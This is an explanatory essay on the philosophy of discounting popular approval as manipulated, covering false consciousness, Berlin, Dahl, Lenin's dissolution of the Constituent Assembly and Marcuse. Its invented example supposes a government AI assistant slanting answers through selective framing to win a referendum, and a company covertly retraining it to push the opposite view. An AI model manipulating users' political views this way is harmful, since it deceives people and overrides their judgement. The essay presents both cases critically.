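# The elitist risk of dismissing popular approval as manipulated

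## What it means to call popular approval manipulated

Critics of a ruler, party or technology sometimes concede that most people support it but argue that the support does not count because propaganda, censorship or slanted information produced it. Philosophers discuss this charge under names such as false consciousness (mistaken beliefs about one's own situation that help keep an unjust order in place) and adaptive preferences (wants that people have adjusted to what they can get). The charge can be true, but it also gives whoever makes it a reason to set aside what a majority says it wants. The elitist risk is that a small group, confident that it sees through the manipulation, ends up deciding for everyone else.

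Suppose a government runs a free AI assistant that most adults use daily, for tax forms and school applications as well as for news. The government wants five more years of emergency powers, which let ministers issue decrees without a vote in parliament. In polls, 55% of citizens approve of the extension, and a referendum by secret ballot gives the same figure. Critics say the assistant produced this approval by answering questions about the extension in ways that favour the government. The government replies that the answers are accurate and that citizens have made up their own minds.

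If all approval counted, however it came about, a government could gain legitimacy by manipulating its citizens, and more thorough manipulation would give it a larger majority to point to. In *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, Song acknowledges the force of this worry, since a regime can win support in any number of ways and support alone shows very little about whether it ought to rule. Song still argues that a certain kind of affirmation can give a state its right to rule, so we need to tell that kind from the rest.

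If critics may instead cancel an approval whenever they judge it manipulated, they hold a power over the public that nobody voted to give them, and they can use it against any result they dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) raises the possibility that accusing someone of false consciousness means only that the person does not support the political programme the critic thinks correct. Buchanan and Levinson (2024), in *Theories of Ideology*, discuss a related worry, that if distorted belief is everywhere, it will distort the critic's assessment too. The government could use this power as well as the opposition. If 55% had voted against the extension, ministers could have blamed hostile newspapers or a foreign campaign and declared the vote worthless.

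### Approval, legitimacy and paternalism

Popular approval is what people say they want or accept, in votes, polls, ratings or protest. Legitimacy is a ruler's or institution's right to hold its power, as distinct from being obeyed or liked. The sociologist Max Weber used the word differently. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a regime is legitimate in Weber's sense when its subjects have faith in it, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. The source of that faith doesn't matter, so effective propaganda can create legitimacy. David Beetham objected that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe it is legitimate. In the invented case, many of the 55% may also believe that a government should not coach voters on its own proposals, so the extension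 could be illegitimate by their own standard.

The oldest argument that approval bears on a right to rule appeals to consent. *Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) separates two questions that philosophers often treat as one. Justifying a type of state means showing that it is morally acceptable and more advantageous than having no state. On the view that Simmons takes from John Locke, whether a particular state is legitimate depends on its actual history with its subjects: they must have freely consented to its power, and it must keep to the terms of their consent. The extension might make the country safer, which would help to justify it, but safety does not show that citizens authorised it. Ticking "approve" in a poll is a much weaker act than consenting to a government, but it matters whether either is done freely, and manipulation puts that in doubt.

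Paternalism is interfering with people's choices for their own good, without their agreement. It need not involve any claim about manipulation, since a government can ban a dangerous drug while accepting that users know what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that manipulation sometimes benefits its target and that most people still find something wrong with it. The critics therefore do not have to prove that the extension is bad for the country.

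### Where persuasion shades into manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving them reasons. Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups their attempts into accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target usually notices, and defining it as trickery excludes peer pressure. Defining it as any influence that is not strictly rational would include dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

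*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses a working distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation by AI systems. Rational persuasion appeals openly to reason, evidence and sound argument, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. People who are rationally persuaded understand how they changed their minds and stand by the new belief, but people who discover that they were manipulated feel "played".

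The extreme cases are easy to recognise. When an assistant sets out the text of the extension, the government's reasons and the opposition's reply, any persuasion is rational, whereas an assistant that invents a terrorist plot is deceiving. Other cases fall in between. Suppose a user asks whether the existing powers have worked, and the assistant replies that 90% of the people detained under them later faced charges. The figure is true, but the assistant leaves out that one detainee in ten had to be released without charge. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate, and the assistant's wording could have the same effect.

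A defender of the assistant can point out that every answer has to put something first and leave something out. Defenders of "nudges" (small, deliberate changes to how a choice appears, meant to steer people towards better decisions) make the same argument about doctors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not permit a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door. What the designers did before the assistant gave its answer therefore matters. If they chose the 90% figure because it answered the question most directly, the answer is incomplete and perhaps careless. If they tried both wordings on a sample of users and kept the one that raised approval, they selected for the effect rather than the quality of the reason, and the charge of manipulation has some basis. However, Jones and Bergen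 give the selective use of facts as their example of where there may be no bright line.

### Insincere, mistaken and illegitimately produced approval

Someone who says the 55% should not count may be making one of several complaints. The simplest is that the approval is insincere. Citizens know that the government runs the assistant, suspect that it stores their conversations, and tell pollsters whatever seems safe. This is called preference falsification, which means saying in public what one does not privately believe, usually from fear or social pressure. It can mislead rulers as well as observers, because people who depend on a ruler have reason to flatter, and the ruler may then badly underestimate the opposition. But falsified approval is a measurement problem, and a secret ballot result of 40% would have exposed the gap between what people told pollsters and what they believed. In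 the invented case the ballot matched the polls, so fear of pollsters does not explain the result.

Another complaint is that people's approval is sincere but mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suburban commuter who votes for a mayor who praises car culture and promises to cut public transport. The cuts will put more cars on the road and make the commuter's trip to work slower. The proper response to such a mistake is argument, and the vote still counts even if it was badly reasoned. Critics also find mistakes too easily. Preferring a near benefit to a distant one is not in itself irrational, so a citizen who accepts some risk to liberty later in exchange for more security now may simply weigh the two differently from the critics.

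The remaining complaint is that people sincerely approve, and may even be right to, but an illegitimate influence produced their approval. This complaint creates the dilemma because neither a more private ballot nor a better argument about the extension would resolve it. According to the encyclopedia, a person holds such a belief only because of certain social facts that are not reasons for holding it, and learning about those facts would undermine it. A citizen held a belief of this sort if she drops her support after learning how the designers picked the 90% figure. If she still approves, she has shown reflective endorsement, the continued acceptance of a belief after learning how one came to hold it.

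In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), the University of Bristol philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a patient who agrees to risky surgery. The patient agrees because everything around him, from novels to school lessons, has taught him that only a productive life has value. Nobody has threatened him, the preference is his own, and its content is not disturbing, since people may value productivity in their own lives. Yet his consent seems less than fully effective, and Pettigrew concludes that the reason must be how the preference was formed.

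But an unjust history is not enough by itself to weaken consent. Pettigrew contrasts the patient with Holt, who never wanted children and has one only because society and a partner apply unfair pressure. Raising the child leads Holt to value the work of a parent. If Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective. For Pettigrew, the difference is how much room and what resources people have to make up their own minds. Holt paid close attention to the work of a parent, while the patient never met an alternative way of thinking. By this test the 55% are a mixed group. A citizen who opposed emergency powers but changed her mind by watching officials use them for a year resembles Holt, even if she never chose to live under them. A citizen who has heard about the powers only from the assistant is closer to the patient.

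In a text reprinted in *Ideology* (Eagleton, 1994), Raymond Geuss distinguishes three grounds for criticising a set of beliefs: they are false, they have a reprehensible function (such as propping up an unjust institution), or they have a tainted origin. The third ground is open to the objection that it commits the genetic fallacy, the error of thinking that the way a belief arose shows whether it is true. That objection has less force when the dispute is about authority rather than truth. A signature given under threat transfers no property, even if the contract was a good one, and manipulated approval may likewise fail to authorise a policy, even a wise one.

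### Discounting approval and overriding people

Discounting an approval means denying that it helps make power legitimate, while overriding people means acting against what they say they want, on the ground that it is not what they really want or need. Discounting does not justify overriding. A surgeon who learns that a patient signed the consent form because his family threatened him must not operate, but this does not permit the surgeon to perform another operation that the patient has refused. In the same way, discounting the 55% removes one support for the extension, but it does not turn those citizens into opponents or give anyone the right to decide for them. Nor does it prove that the extension is illegitimate, since the government may have other grounds for it. Bernard Williams's critical theory principle, on which acceptance of a power does not count if that same power produced it,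 is a rule for discounting in this sense.

Discounting approval already treats some people harshly, because it adjusts the total. If the assistant raised the government's support from 49 to 55 percent, the government would have no majority without it. Yet 49 of every 55 supporters would have approved anyway. Experiments on persuasion can help estimate the six-point increase, but nobody can identify which supporters the assistant persuaded.

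Some philosophers see a closer link between discounting approval and overriding it. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) starts from the idea that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) reports Enoch's view that choices that are not fully autonomous lose the usual protection against interference by others. Even if that is right, it remains an open question who may interfere with such choices, by what means and for what reason.

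How much discounting popular approval differs from overriding it in practice depends on who is judging. A critic who holds no office can publish the assistant's answers, argue that the referendum gave ministers no mandate, and call for another vote. Citizens remain free to vote as before. The critic would move from discounting to overriding by urging officials to ignore the next result too, even if that vote were held under fair conditions.

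A court has a harder time staying on the right side of the line, because its rulings take effect. Judges might hold that the referendum cannot support the extension and order a new one, after some months in which the assistant presents the case on both sides. That discounts the first result, at a real cost to citizens who meant their votes and now have to wait. If the judges instead forbid the extension permanently because properly informed citizens would never want it, they have replaced an actual vote with an imaginary one. (They might also strike it down because the constitution does not allow it. In that case they need no view about anybody's state of mind.)

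A vanguard is a group that claims to know a people's true interests and to act for them before they agree. Using the same evidence as the critic, it might seize the ministries, cancel the powers and postpone elections until citizens have recovered their judgement. It would probably call this obedience to the people. Unlike a paternalist, who admits that citizens want the extension and that he is blocking it, a vanguard that appeals to what citizens *really* want denies any conflict with them, and so leaves them no way to register one.

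Unlike critics and judges, the company that built the model behind the assistant can change the approval directly. It could test the assistant for slant, publish the results, have the assistant tell users about them and present the opposition's case alongside the government's, and then accept whatever users conclude. Or it could quietly retrain the assistant to argue against the extension until support falls to 45%. This would override the citizens by the same method that the critics attributed to the government, and the 45% would be no more the citizens' own verdict than the 55% was.

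## The case for taking people at their word

The vanguard, the court and the company in these examples all second-guess what people say they want. The simplest way to stop them would be a rule against doing so. Under that rule, the 55% who voted for the emergency powers are taken to have wanted them, ministers may rely on the result, and opponents have to win the next vote rather than explain this one away. Several arguments support such a rule, though few of the writers who make them would accept it without exceptions.

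### Berlin on the "real" self

In his 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how a ruler can come to coerce people in the name of their own freedom. Berlin defined negative liberty as the absence of interference by others, and positive liberty as being one's own master. Positive liberty begins with an ordinary wish to make one's own decisions and answer for them.

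Berlin traces in stages how the wish to be one's own master changes. People with this wish notice that they can also be slaves to their passions. They begin to speak of two selves, a higher one that reasons and plans and a lower one made up of impulses that need discipline. Some philosophers then enlarge the higher self into a tribe, a church or a state, which may bring the individual into line as a wayward member.

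Berlin thinks this way of talking is plausible because we are sometimes right to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were better informed. A health officer who quarantines a family against its wishes need only claim that the family would not resist if it knew what she knows. But she may go further and claim that the family already wants the quarantine, because its members have a rational will, unknown to them, that aims at it. Once she believes that, their protests no longer count against her. Berlin writes that a ruler who takes this view can bully, oppress and torture people on behalf of their real selves.

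It is a mistake, which Berlin calls a "monstrous impersonation", to treat what a person would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. A critic of the referendum might say that most citizens would reject the extension if they heard both sides. A second vote could test that prediction. But if she says that most citizens *really* reject the extension, no vote can prove her wrong, because she can blame any contrary result on the lower self.

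Berlin finds the same pattern in a legislator who starts from Kant. The legislator believes that a rational law takes away nobody's freedom, because every rational person would approve of it. Anyone who objects must to that extent be irrational, so the legislator treats the objection as a reason for more discipline. People resent this diagnosis even when it is correct. Berlin thinks they often want politics to recognize them as agents with wills of their own, which is why some of them prefer bad government by their own people to careful government by outsiders. A court insults a citizen by telling her, even correctly, that she did not know her own mind when she voted.

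However, Berlin is describing how one idea historically turned into another, and he says that the steps were not always logically reputable. His argument doesn't rule out discounting a result without claiming anything about what people want deep down. It does give a strong reason to distrust anyone who responds to a majority by announcing what the majority truly wanted.

### Dahl on guardians

Someone who judges whether people's approval has been manipulated also has to be good at judging this. In *Democracy and its critics*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1989) used the word "guardianship" for rule by a specially qualified minority, which Plato had proposed as an alternative to democracy. Dahl explained the idea in one chapter and criticized it in another.

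In an essay adapted from another of his books, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl says guardians would need moral knowledge of what the public good is, technical knowledge of how to achieve it, and virtue. By virtue he means the ability and the will to pursue the public good.

A decision about emergency powers calls for factual knowledge, moral judgment and integrity. A police chief may know how many plots the powers have stopped without knowing how much liberty is worth giving up to stop one. A moral philosopher may have thought hard about that question and know nothing about plots. Either of them could be right about everything and still, after a few years in office, come to favour whatever keeps them there. An examination can test a candidate's knowledge of statistics, but no examination that everyone accepts can test whether she knows what is good for a country. Her decent behaviour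 before taking power is also weak evidence of how she will behave afterwards.

Berlin reports that the nineteenth-century French philosopher Auguste Comte asked why we should allow free thinking in morals or politics if we do not allow it in chemistry or biology. The comparison works only if morality, like chemistry, has experts whom outsiders can recognise. On Berlin's reading, Kant denied that morality has such experts, because he thought moral judgement uses a faculty that all human beings share.

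Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, summarises Dahl's defence of democracy in three claims: ordinary people are no less competent than any elite at judging moral truth; no elite will act on moral truth unless the people control that elite; and only the people can say who belongs to the elite. The last claim bears most directly on manipulation. Suppose parliament wants a panel to decide which approvals were genuine. If voters elect the panel, they rely on the same judgement that the panel was set up to check. If the members choose one another, nobody outside can tell whether they are guardians or usurpers.

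Shaveko rejects all three claims, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably develop further than others, and is therefore willing to question universal suffrage. Few people would deny that political skill varies, but we would still have to identify the people with better judgment and keep them honest, which were Dahl's difficulties.

A better reply is that many charges of manipulation can be settled without guardians. To find out how the assistant's designers chose the 90% figure, an investigator needs the company's records and some statistics, but no view about the good of the country. Dahl's argument applies again when she has to say how much slanting is enough to spoil a referendum, because that is partly a moral judgement and her training gives her no special authority to make it.

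### Obedience without stupidity

Much of the suspicion of popular approval starts from the question of why people put up with bad rulers they greatly outnumber. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie blamed their gullibility. Roberts, in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, quotes him comparing people lured into servitude by plays, games and spectacles to birds and fish that take the bait. La Boétie exempted a few, "better born than the others", who never got used to the yoke, and Roberts points out that La Boétie was writing for people like himself.

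In *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987), the French philosopher Jacques Rancière argued that a teacher who explains things needs pupils who cannot understand them unaided, more than the pupils need the teacher. Critics who explain to the oppressed why they obey are in a similar position, since they would have nothing to reveal to people who already understood their situation. Lenin and Herbert Marcuse, who both thought that workers could mistake their own interests, are obvious targets of this argument. It suggests that such critics have a motive to find ignorance, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully. But critics with this motive can still be right, because some people do misunderstand their situation.

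Joseph Heath (2000), in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self-defeating Behavior*, explains obedience without assuming that people are ignorant. He thinks Marx and his followers were wrong to attribute obedience to irrationality. In many cases people face a collective action problem, in which each person acts sensibly but together they produce a result that none of them wants.

Barrett, in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, follows the philosopher Michael Rosen in describing how subjects decide whether to revolt. Each subject would most like the others to revolt while she stays safely at home. Her second choice is a general revolt that she joins, her third is no revolt, and her last is to revolt alone. Staying at home gets her first choice instead of her second if the others revolt, and her third instead of her last if they don't. So she stays at home whatever she expects the others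 to do. Since they all reason the same way, nobody revolts, even though they would all prefer a general revolt to none. A pamphlet explaining that the regime is bad would not change their decision, because they already know that it is.

Some less selfish subjects may prefer joining a revolt to letting others fight it for them. They can revolt only if they can assure one another that enough people will turn up, and an oppressive regime can make that very hard. Rosen accepts that obedience to such a regime is a puzzle, but finds the theory of ideology an unsatisfactory answer.

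Heath also sees a practical advantage in his approach. Critics who call people irrational insult those they are trying to help, and some of those people will assert their independence by rejecting the criticism.

This explains obedience better than it explains approval. Fear of standing alone can keep a citizen off the streets, but not make her vote for emergency powers in a secret ballot, where she could safely vote against them, so something else must explain the 55%. Heath's argument counts more against rulers who cite quiet streets as proof that people are content, because a population that hates its government may be just as quiet.

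Deception can also make a solvable collective action problem unsolvable, as Barrett shows with a story about two prisoners. They are friends, and each would keep silent if he expected the other to. The police lie to each about the other until both believe they are enemies, and each then prefers to inform whatever the other does. If they learn that the police lied, they can trust each other again and both may keep silent. A ruler who uses invented stories to turn two groups of subjects against each other does the same on a larger scale, and a critic who exposes the stories makes joint resistance possible. Allen Buchanan, in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, adds that some people do not revolt because they have come to think that their situation is natural or that nobody is oppressing them.

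So neither explanation rules out the other. *Ideology vs. Collective Action* finds that the attempts to refute one of them outright all fail, and recommends deciding between them case by case. In *Rationality and Charity*, Thagard and Nisbett take a similar position on the wider question of when to call people irrational. They support a moderate principle of charity, under which we should be slow to do so but may do so on good evidence. They argue that stronger principles would hinder us from understanding how people behave and helping them to behave better.

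### Beliefs that help the people who hold them

Brian Kogelmann (2024) makes a different case for charity in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*. He accepts that oppressed people sometimes hold false beliefs that help keep them oppressed, but thinks the usual account of how they acquire these beliefs is incomplete. On that account, the powerful own the newspapers, schools and churches, so nobody hears any other views.

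Kogelmann imagines two newspapers, both owned by members of the ruling class. The first defends the existing order. If many readers would rather see that order criticised, the second owner can win them by criticising it, and some owners will choose profit over class loyalty. So if every newspaper defends the order, it must be partly because readers want that. He supports this argument with studies in which propaganda worked mainly on people already inclined to agree with it.

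People might want such beliefs to protect their self-respect. It is painful to think that others have sacrificed your interests to their own, and a woman who gave up a career to raise children may find it easier to believe that a woman's place is in the home. Another reason is motivation, which Kogelmann explains using models by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. In a country with a thin welfare state, people who fail can expect little help, so they benefit from believing that hard work is rewarded, which motivates them to work. They then see less need for welfare spending, so the state stays small and the belief stays useful. According to figures Kogelmann cites, 29% of Americans think that the poor are trapped in poverty, compared with 60% of Europeans, although rates of social mobility do not differ much.

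If this is right, correcting someone's beliefs can harm her. In Kogelmann's ranking, a person is best off with accurate beliefs in a system that does not oppress her, but under oppression she is better off with a comforting false belief than an accurate one. A critic who changes the minds of a small group will probably not bring the system down, and so will leave that group worse off unless enough other people follow. Kogelmann says he does not know how to resolve this dilemma.

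Kogelmann's argument is a better reason for caution in criticising people's beliefs than for treating those beliefs as a grant of authority. He compares holding such a belief to driving a car that burns too much fuel. One more driver makes almost no difference, but millions of them warm the planet. In the same way, a belief can serve each person who holds it and also help to preserve the conditions that make it useful. If some citizens back the emergency powers because trusting the government helps them sleep, that does not show that ministers should have the powers. But his argument does make it harder to believe that rulers simply instil approval in passive citizens. If people went looking for a belief, a critic has to account for their part in acquiring it.

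### Disch on opinion without an untouched original

Calling approval manufactured may suggest that people had some other opinion before anyone interfered. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, the political theorist Lisa Disch (2011) starts from research that makes this doubtful. Scholars expect a democracy to respond to what its citizens want, but find that what citizens want depends on context. Disch blames the expectation, not the citizens. In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, she writes that political groups form and work out their interests in response to proposals that come "from the top down".

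In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch says that Americans in the 1970s did not worry much about lead in petrol. Other people did, and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded fuel. Slogans such as "Medicare for All" also introduce ideas to voters, and Disch thinks democracy is working well when they bring people into politics. Even Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement that prided itself on having no leaders, recruited people by describing society as the 99% against the rest.

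Disch accepts this for an egalitarian reason. People seldom organise themselves in large numbers, and the very rich are the most likely to do so, when they think their property is under threat. If only spontaneous opinion counted, poorer citizens would lose most, because they more often need someone to organise them and put a demand into words. So critics cannot dismiss the 55% referendum vote for the extension merely because ministers campaigned for it. A vote against it would also have owed something to the opposition's slogans.

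Disch still thinks some ways of forming opinion are better than others. Her example of manipulation is the run-up to the Iraq war. Drawing on an article by the journalist Mark Danner, she says American and British leaders had already agreed to go to war when they staged a search for weapons and an ultimatum to Saddam Hussein. She considers this worse than a lie because they pretended to be making up their minds to win support for a decision they had already made.

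Drawing the line there requires finding out only whether leaders were doing what they claimed to be doing, which can often be established from documents, and not what the public would have wanted if left alone. The government in the invented case offers its assistant as a source of information, so if officials were choosing its answers for their effect on the vote, they were staging something too. In her 2011 article, Disch judges legitimacy by what she calls reflexivity, which is roughly how well the political system as a whole brings out objections from the people leaders claim to represent. A campaign that rivals can answer will do better on that test than one whose organisers have silenced them.

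### What the rule would reward

Berlin himself supplies the main objection to a rule against asking how approval was won. If freedom meant being able to do what one wishes, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" could free his subjects by conditioning them to give up their old wishes and embrace the life he had planned for them. Berlin rejects this definition because he thinks such a tyrant would have created "the very antithesis of political freedom". The rule has the same defect, since it gives a ruler as much credit for approval won by shutting newspapers as for approval won by governing well.

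This also limits Kogelmann's argument about the two newspapers, which assumes that the second owner is free to print what readers want. If the government can jail her, uniform coverage is no longer evidence of demand. A government may not even need to jail anyone if most adults get their news from its own assistant and no rival is nearly as widely used.

A defender of the rule can reply that the losers of any vote will accuse the winners of controlling the news. Officials who can throw out manufactured majorities will also throw out real ones, so it may be better to accept a few fraudulent results than to leave every result open to challenge. This is a serious argument, and its strength depends partly on how common each abuse is. But it relies on the next vote to correct a bad result. People usually correct their mistakes after hearing new arguments, and a ruler who controls what they hear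 can block those arguments and may win the next vote the same way.

An absolute rule therefore goes too far, but a strong presumption in favour of what people say is still justified. Critics who want to discount an approval need evidence of what the powerful did to obtain it, such as whom they silenced or what they staged. They cannot simply argue that anyone who disagrees with them must be confused. Barrett, who defends the criticism of ideology, agrees that its practitioners bear a heavy burden of proof, partly because the people they think deluded may genuinely and reasonably disagree with them. For the referendum, company records of how staff chose the 90% figure could help to meet that burden, unlike a survey showing that most civil liberties lawyers would have voted the other way.

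## The case for acting on people's real interests

If rulers control what people hear, critics who wait for the next vote to bring change may wait for ever. Defenders of a vanguard concluded that it should act first and win people's agreement afterwards. The best-known version of this view comes from the Russian revolutionary Vladimir Lenin and the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács. Lenin acted on it in January 1918, when his government closed an elected assembly.

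### What workers would think

Both men were Marxists, who divide society into classes by people's place in production. Workers live by selling their labour, and capitalists own the factories and employ them. Lukács (1920), in *Class Consciousness*, thought we can infer the thoughts and feelings that people in a given position would have if they could fully assess their situation and the interests that arise from it. He defined class consciousness as these rational reactions, which the theorist "imputes" to the position. It is "neither the sum nor the average" of what the members of the class think, so polling every worker would not reveal it.

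Lukács takes one of his examples, the wage, from Marx. Because her employer pays her by the day, a worker naturally believes that her pay covers all ten hours she works. On Marx's theory it covers only some of them, and the employer keeps the value of what she produces in the rest. Lukács says that such a false consciousness can be understandable, and even "right", given a person's situation, while still missing how society as a whole works. According to *Reification of Consciousness*, he claims in his early essays only that workers may hold particular beliefs that contradict their genuine interest, which few people would dispute.

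But someone has to decide which beliefs to impute to workers. If Marx was wrong about wages, then the worker whom Lukács imagines as fully informed shares Marx's mistake. No vote could expose that error, just as no vote could expose a mistake about the "real" self that Berlin criticised.

In his 1902 pamphlet *What Is to Be Done?*, Lenin argued that workers, left to their own efforts, reach only "trade-union consciousness". They see that they need to combine, fight their employers and press the government for labour laws, but they do not conclude that the whole system must go. Socialist theory, he wrote, came from educated members of the propertied classes, Marx among them, and socialists had to bring it to the workers from outside. He thought workers would not reach it unaided because the ideas of the ruling class were older, more fully worked out and much more widely circulated. Lukács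 later said that he had meant the same thing as Lenin by "imputed consciousness", the views workers would hold if they fully understood their situation.

This is plausible as a claim about education, since most people learn their economics from someone else. But Lenin also thought that people could choose only "either bourgeois or socialist ideology", and that any departure from socialist ideology strengthened bourgeois ideology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ideology, this led to a shorthand in which the correct party line was "class consciousness" and any deviation was "false consciousness". A worker's disagreement with the party therefore counted as evidence that she needed the party.

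### The Constituent Assembly

In 1917 Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, had to decide what to do about an election it had lost. Russian revolutionaries had long demanded a constituent assembly, an elected body that would give the country a constitution. After the tsar abdicated in March, a Provisional Government promised one and eventually set the vote for 25 November. The Bolsheviks overthrew that government on 7 November (25 October in the Russian calendar, hence the "October Revolution"), but they let the election go ahead. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Constituent Assembly*, says this gave them time, because many of their opponents saw them as another temporary government.

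Lenin (1919) analysed a count that covered 54 of the 79 constituencies and 36 million votes. The Socialist-Revolutionaries (SRs), a peasant party, and their sister parties among Ukrainians, Muslims and other peoples won 58%. The Bolsheviks won 25%. The liberal Cadets and other parties that Lenin classed with landowners and business won 13%. The Mensheviks, who were moderate Marxists, and some small socialist groups together won about 5%. The Bolsheviks came first in Petrograd and Moscow but won only 10% in Siberia. In the Assembly, they held 183 of the 767 seats, against 324 for the Russian SRs.

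The Bolsheviks governed in the name of the soviets, councils of workers, soldiers and peasants. In mid-December, Lenin (1917) told the soviets' executive in *Meeting Of The All-Russia Central Executive Committee* that, class war aside, he knew of no "more perfect institution" for determining the people's will than the Constituent Assembly. Less than two weeks later, in *Theses On The Constituent Assembly*, Lenin (1917) explained why this Assembly did not express it. The Socialist Revolutionaries had submitted a single list of candidates in October and then split, and their left wing had joined the Bolsheviks in government. Peasants who favoured the left wing had therefore voted for a list full of its opponents. Most voters also could not yet know what the October Revolution meant. The new government had only since published the old regime's secret treaties, agreed an armistice and opened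 peace talks, which allowed people to judge its policy by results. Lenin added that the interests of the revolution stood higher than the Assembly's formal rights in any case.

His complaints about the lists and the timing are reasons to doubt the result, but his appeal to the revolution's interests would apply just as well to a flawless election.

The complaint about the lists had some substance. The historian Oliver Radkey, who studied the election, agreed that people had voted for the SR label without distinguishing the two wings. Where the wings ran separately, as in Petrograd and the Baltic Fleet, the left did better. But this does not show that the Bolsheviks and their allies had a majority. The Bolsheviks had 183 seats, so the alliance needed another 201 for a majority, or 62% of all the Russian SRs' seats. A few weeks later the two wings won roughly equal support in the peasants'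 soviets. An equal split of the SR seats would have given the allies 345, 39 short of a majority unless smaller parties joined them.

New elections could have settled the question, and Lenin proposed them, but he required the Assembly to recognise Soviet power without reservation, along with its policy on peace, land and workers' control. Voters could then have replaced their deputies but not the government. According to an editorial note in Lenin's collected works, the bureau of the Bolshevik group in the Assembly opposed the leadership's line, but the group adopted Lenin's theses unanimously after a long debate.

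The Assembly met in Petrograd on 18 January 1918. That morning soldiers loyal to the government had fired on a crowd marching in support of the Assembly. The deputies refused, by 237 votes to 136, to endorse the new government's decrees, and the Bolsheviks and Left SRs walked out. At about four in the morning the commander of the guard told the chairman that his men were tired and everybody should go home. The deputies came back the next day and found the building locked. In his draft of the decree dissolving the Assembly, Lenin (1918) wrote that the Assembly reflected an old balance of political forces, and that the working classes had learned by experience that parliaments of this kind had outlived their purpose. The soviets' executive passed the decree with two votes against and five abstentions.

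Few people protested. The historian Orlando Figes argues that most peasants saw the Assembly as a distant affair of party chiefs. That may explain why they did not defend it, but it does not show that those who voted for the SRs supported Lenin.

In *The Russian Revolution*, written in 1918 and published only in 1922, the Polish-born Marxist Rosa Luxemburg supported the revolution and accepted much of Lenin's complaint. She thought the Bolsheviks were right not to entrust the country to an Assembly that reflected the Russia of yesterday. But she argued that they should then have annulled it and held new elections without delay. Instead, Leon Trotsky, who had led the revolution with Lenin, generalized from the defects of this one Assembly, claiming that elections are too cumbersome to keep up with a revolution.

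Luxemburg wrote that Trotsky saw deputies as reflecting only the public mood of polling day, the way starlight shows a star as it was when the light set out. She replied that public pressure keeps working on deputies after their election. For example, England's Long Parliament began with a Speaker on his knees before the king and ended by proclaiming a republic. She accepted that elected bodies have faults, but thought abolishing democracy was worse, because it blocks the people's active political life, which is the only thing that can correct those faults.

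Russians elected the Assembly after the October Revolution, not before it as Luxemburg believed, so it was, if anything, less out of date than she thought. *Rosa Luxemburg, "The Russian revolution"*, an essay on the history of her text, reports that scholars still dispute whether she later changed her mind about the dissolution, but her argument does not depend on whether she did.

### Power first, agreement later

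By December 1919, in the middle of a civil war, Lenin was defending the seizure of power on broader grounds. He called universal suffrage an index of how well each class understands its problems. He thought most people cannot understand them well under capitalism, because they live in ignorance and the ruling class owns "a gigantic apparatus of falsehood and deception". A workers' party that waits for a majority therefore lets its enemies decide the outcome, he argued, so it should take power first and then use the state to win the majority. A minority may do this because the working class expresses the "real interests" of nearly everyone who works. Many of these people will never support its rule in advance, and only later experience will convince them that it is "inevitable, proper and legitimate".

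Lenin described how this had worked in Russia. Hours after taking power, the Bolsheviks issued a decree that took the landowners' estates without compensation. They copied it word for word from peasant demands that the Socialist Revolutionaries had published. Peasants warmed to the new government because of its policies on land and peace. They turned against it when it signed a humiliating treaty with Germany and made them hand over surplus grain at fixed prices. After months under the anti-Bolshevik commanders Kolchak and Denikin, many supported the Bolsheviks again.

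This is a better argument than Lukács's, because it relies on what people learn for themselves. Someone who has lived under two governments knows things that a voter in November 1917 did not. But the peasants were comparing only two armies, and preferring the Bolsheviks to Kolchak does not show that they agreed the Bolsheviks should rule alone. Lenin insisted that there was "no third course", but the party most peasants had voted for had offered one until his government closed the Assembly, where that party was the largest.

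What people were approving also matters. Markevich and Castaneda Dower's *Democratic Support for the Bolshevik Revolution* compares districts in the 1917 election and finds that industrial workers did vote for the Bolsheviks, and that citizens rewarded the party for redistribution that ran against its own long-run aims. A peasant who supports a party because it gave him land has not necessarily endorsed its later plans for that land.

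### Marcuse and the question of who may say

By the 1960s, workers in rich countries had votes, unions and cars, and few of them wanted a revolution. The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought their contentment helped to preserve an unjust society. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he defined false needs as those that particular social interests impose on individuals to repress them, and that perpetuate toil, aggression and injustice. He included most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. Satisfying such needs might make people happy, but he thought this happiness was not worth protecting if it stopped them from seeing what was wrong with their society.

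Marcuse then conceded that, in the last analysis, individuals must decide for themselves which of their needs are true and which are false. But he argued that their answer counts only if they are free to give it, and that people manipulated down to their instincts are not free. He also said that no tribunal could justly claim the right to decide for them. He was left asking how people so effectively dominated could create the conditions of their own freedom, and he admitted that objecting to a tribunal did not settle that question.

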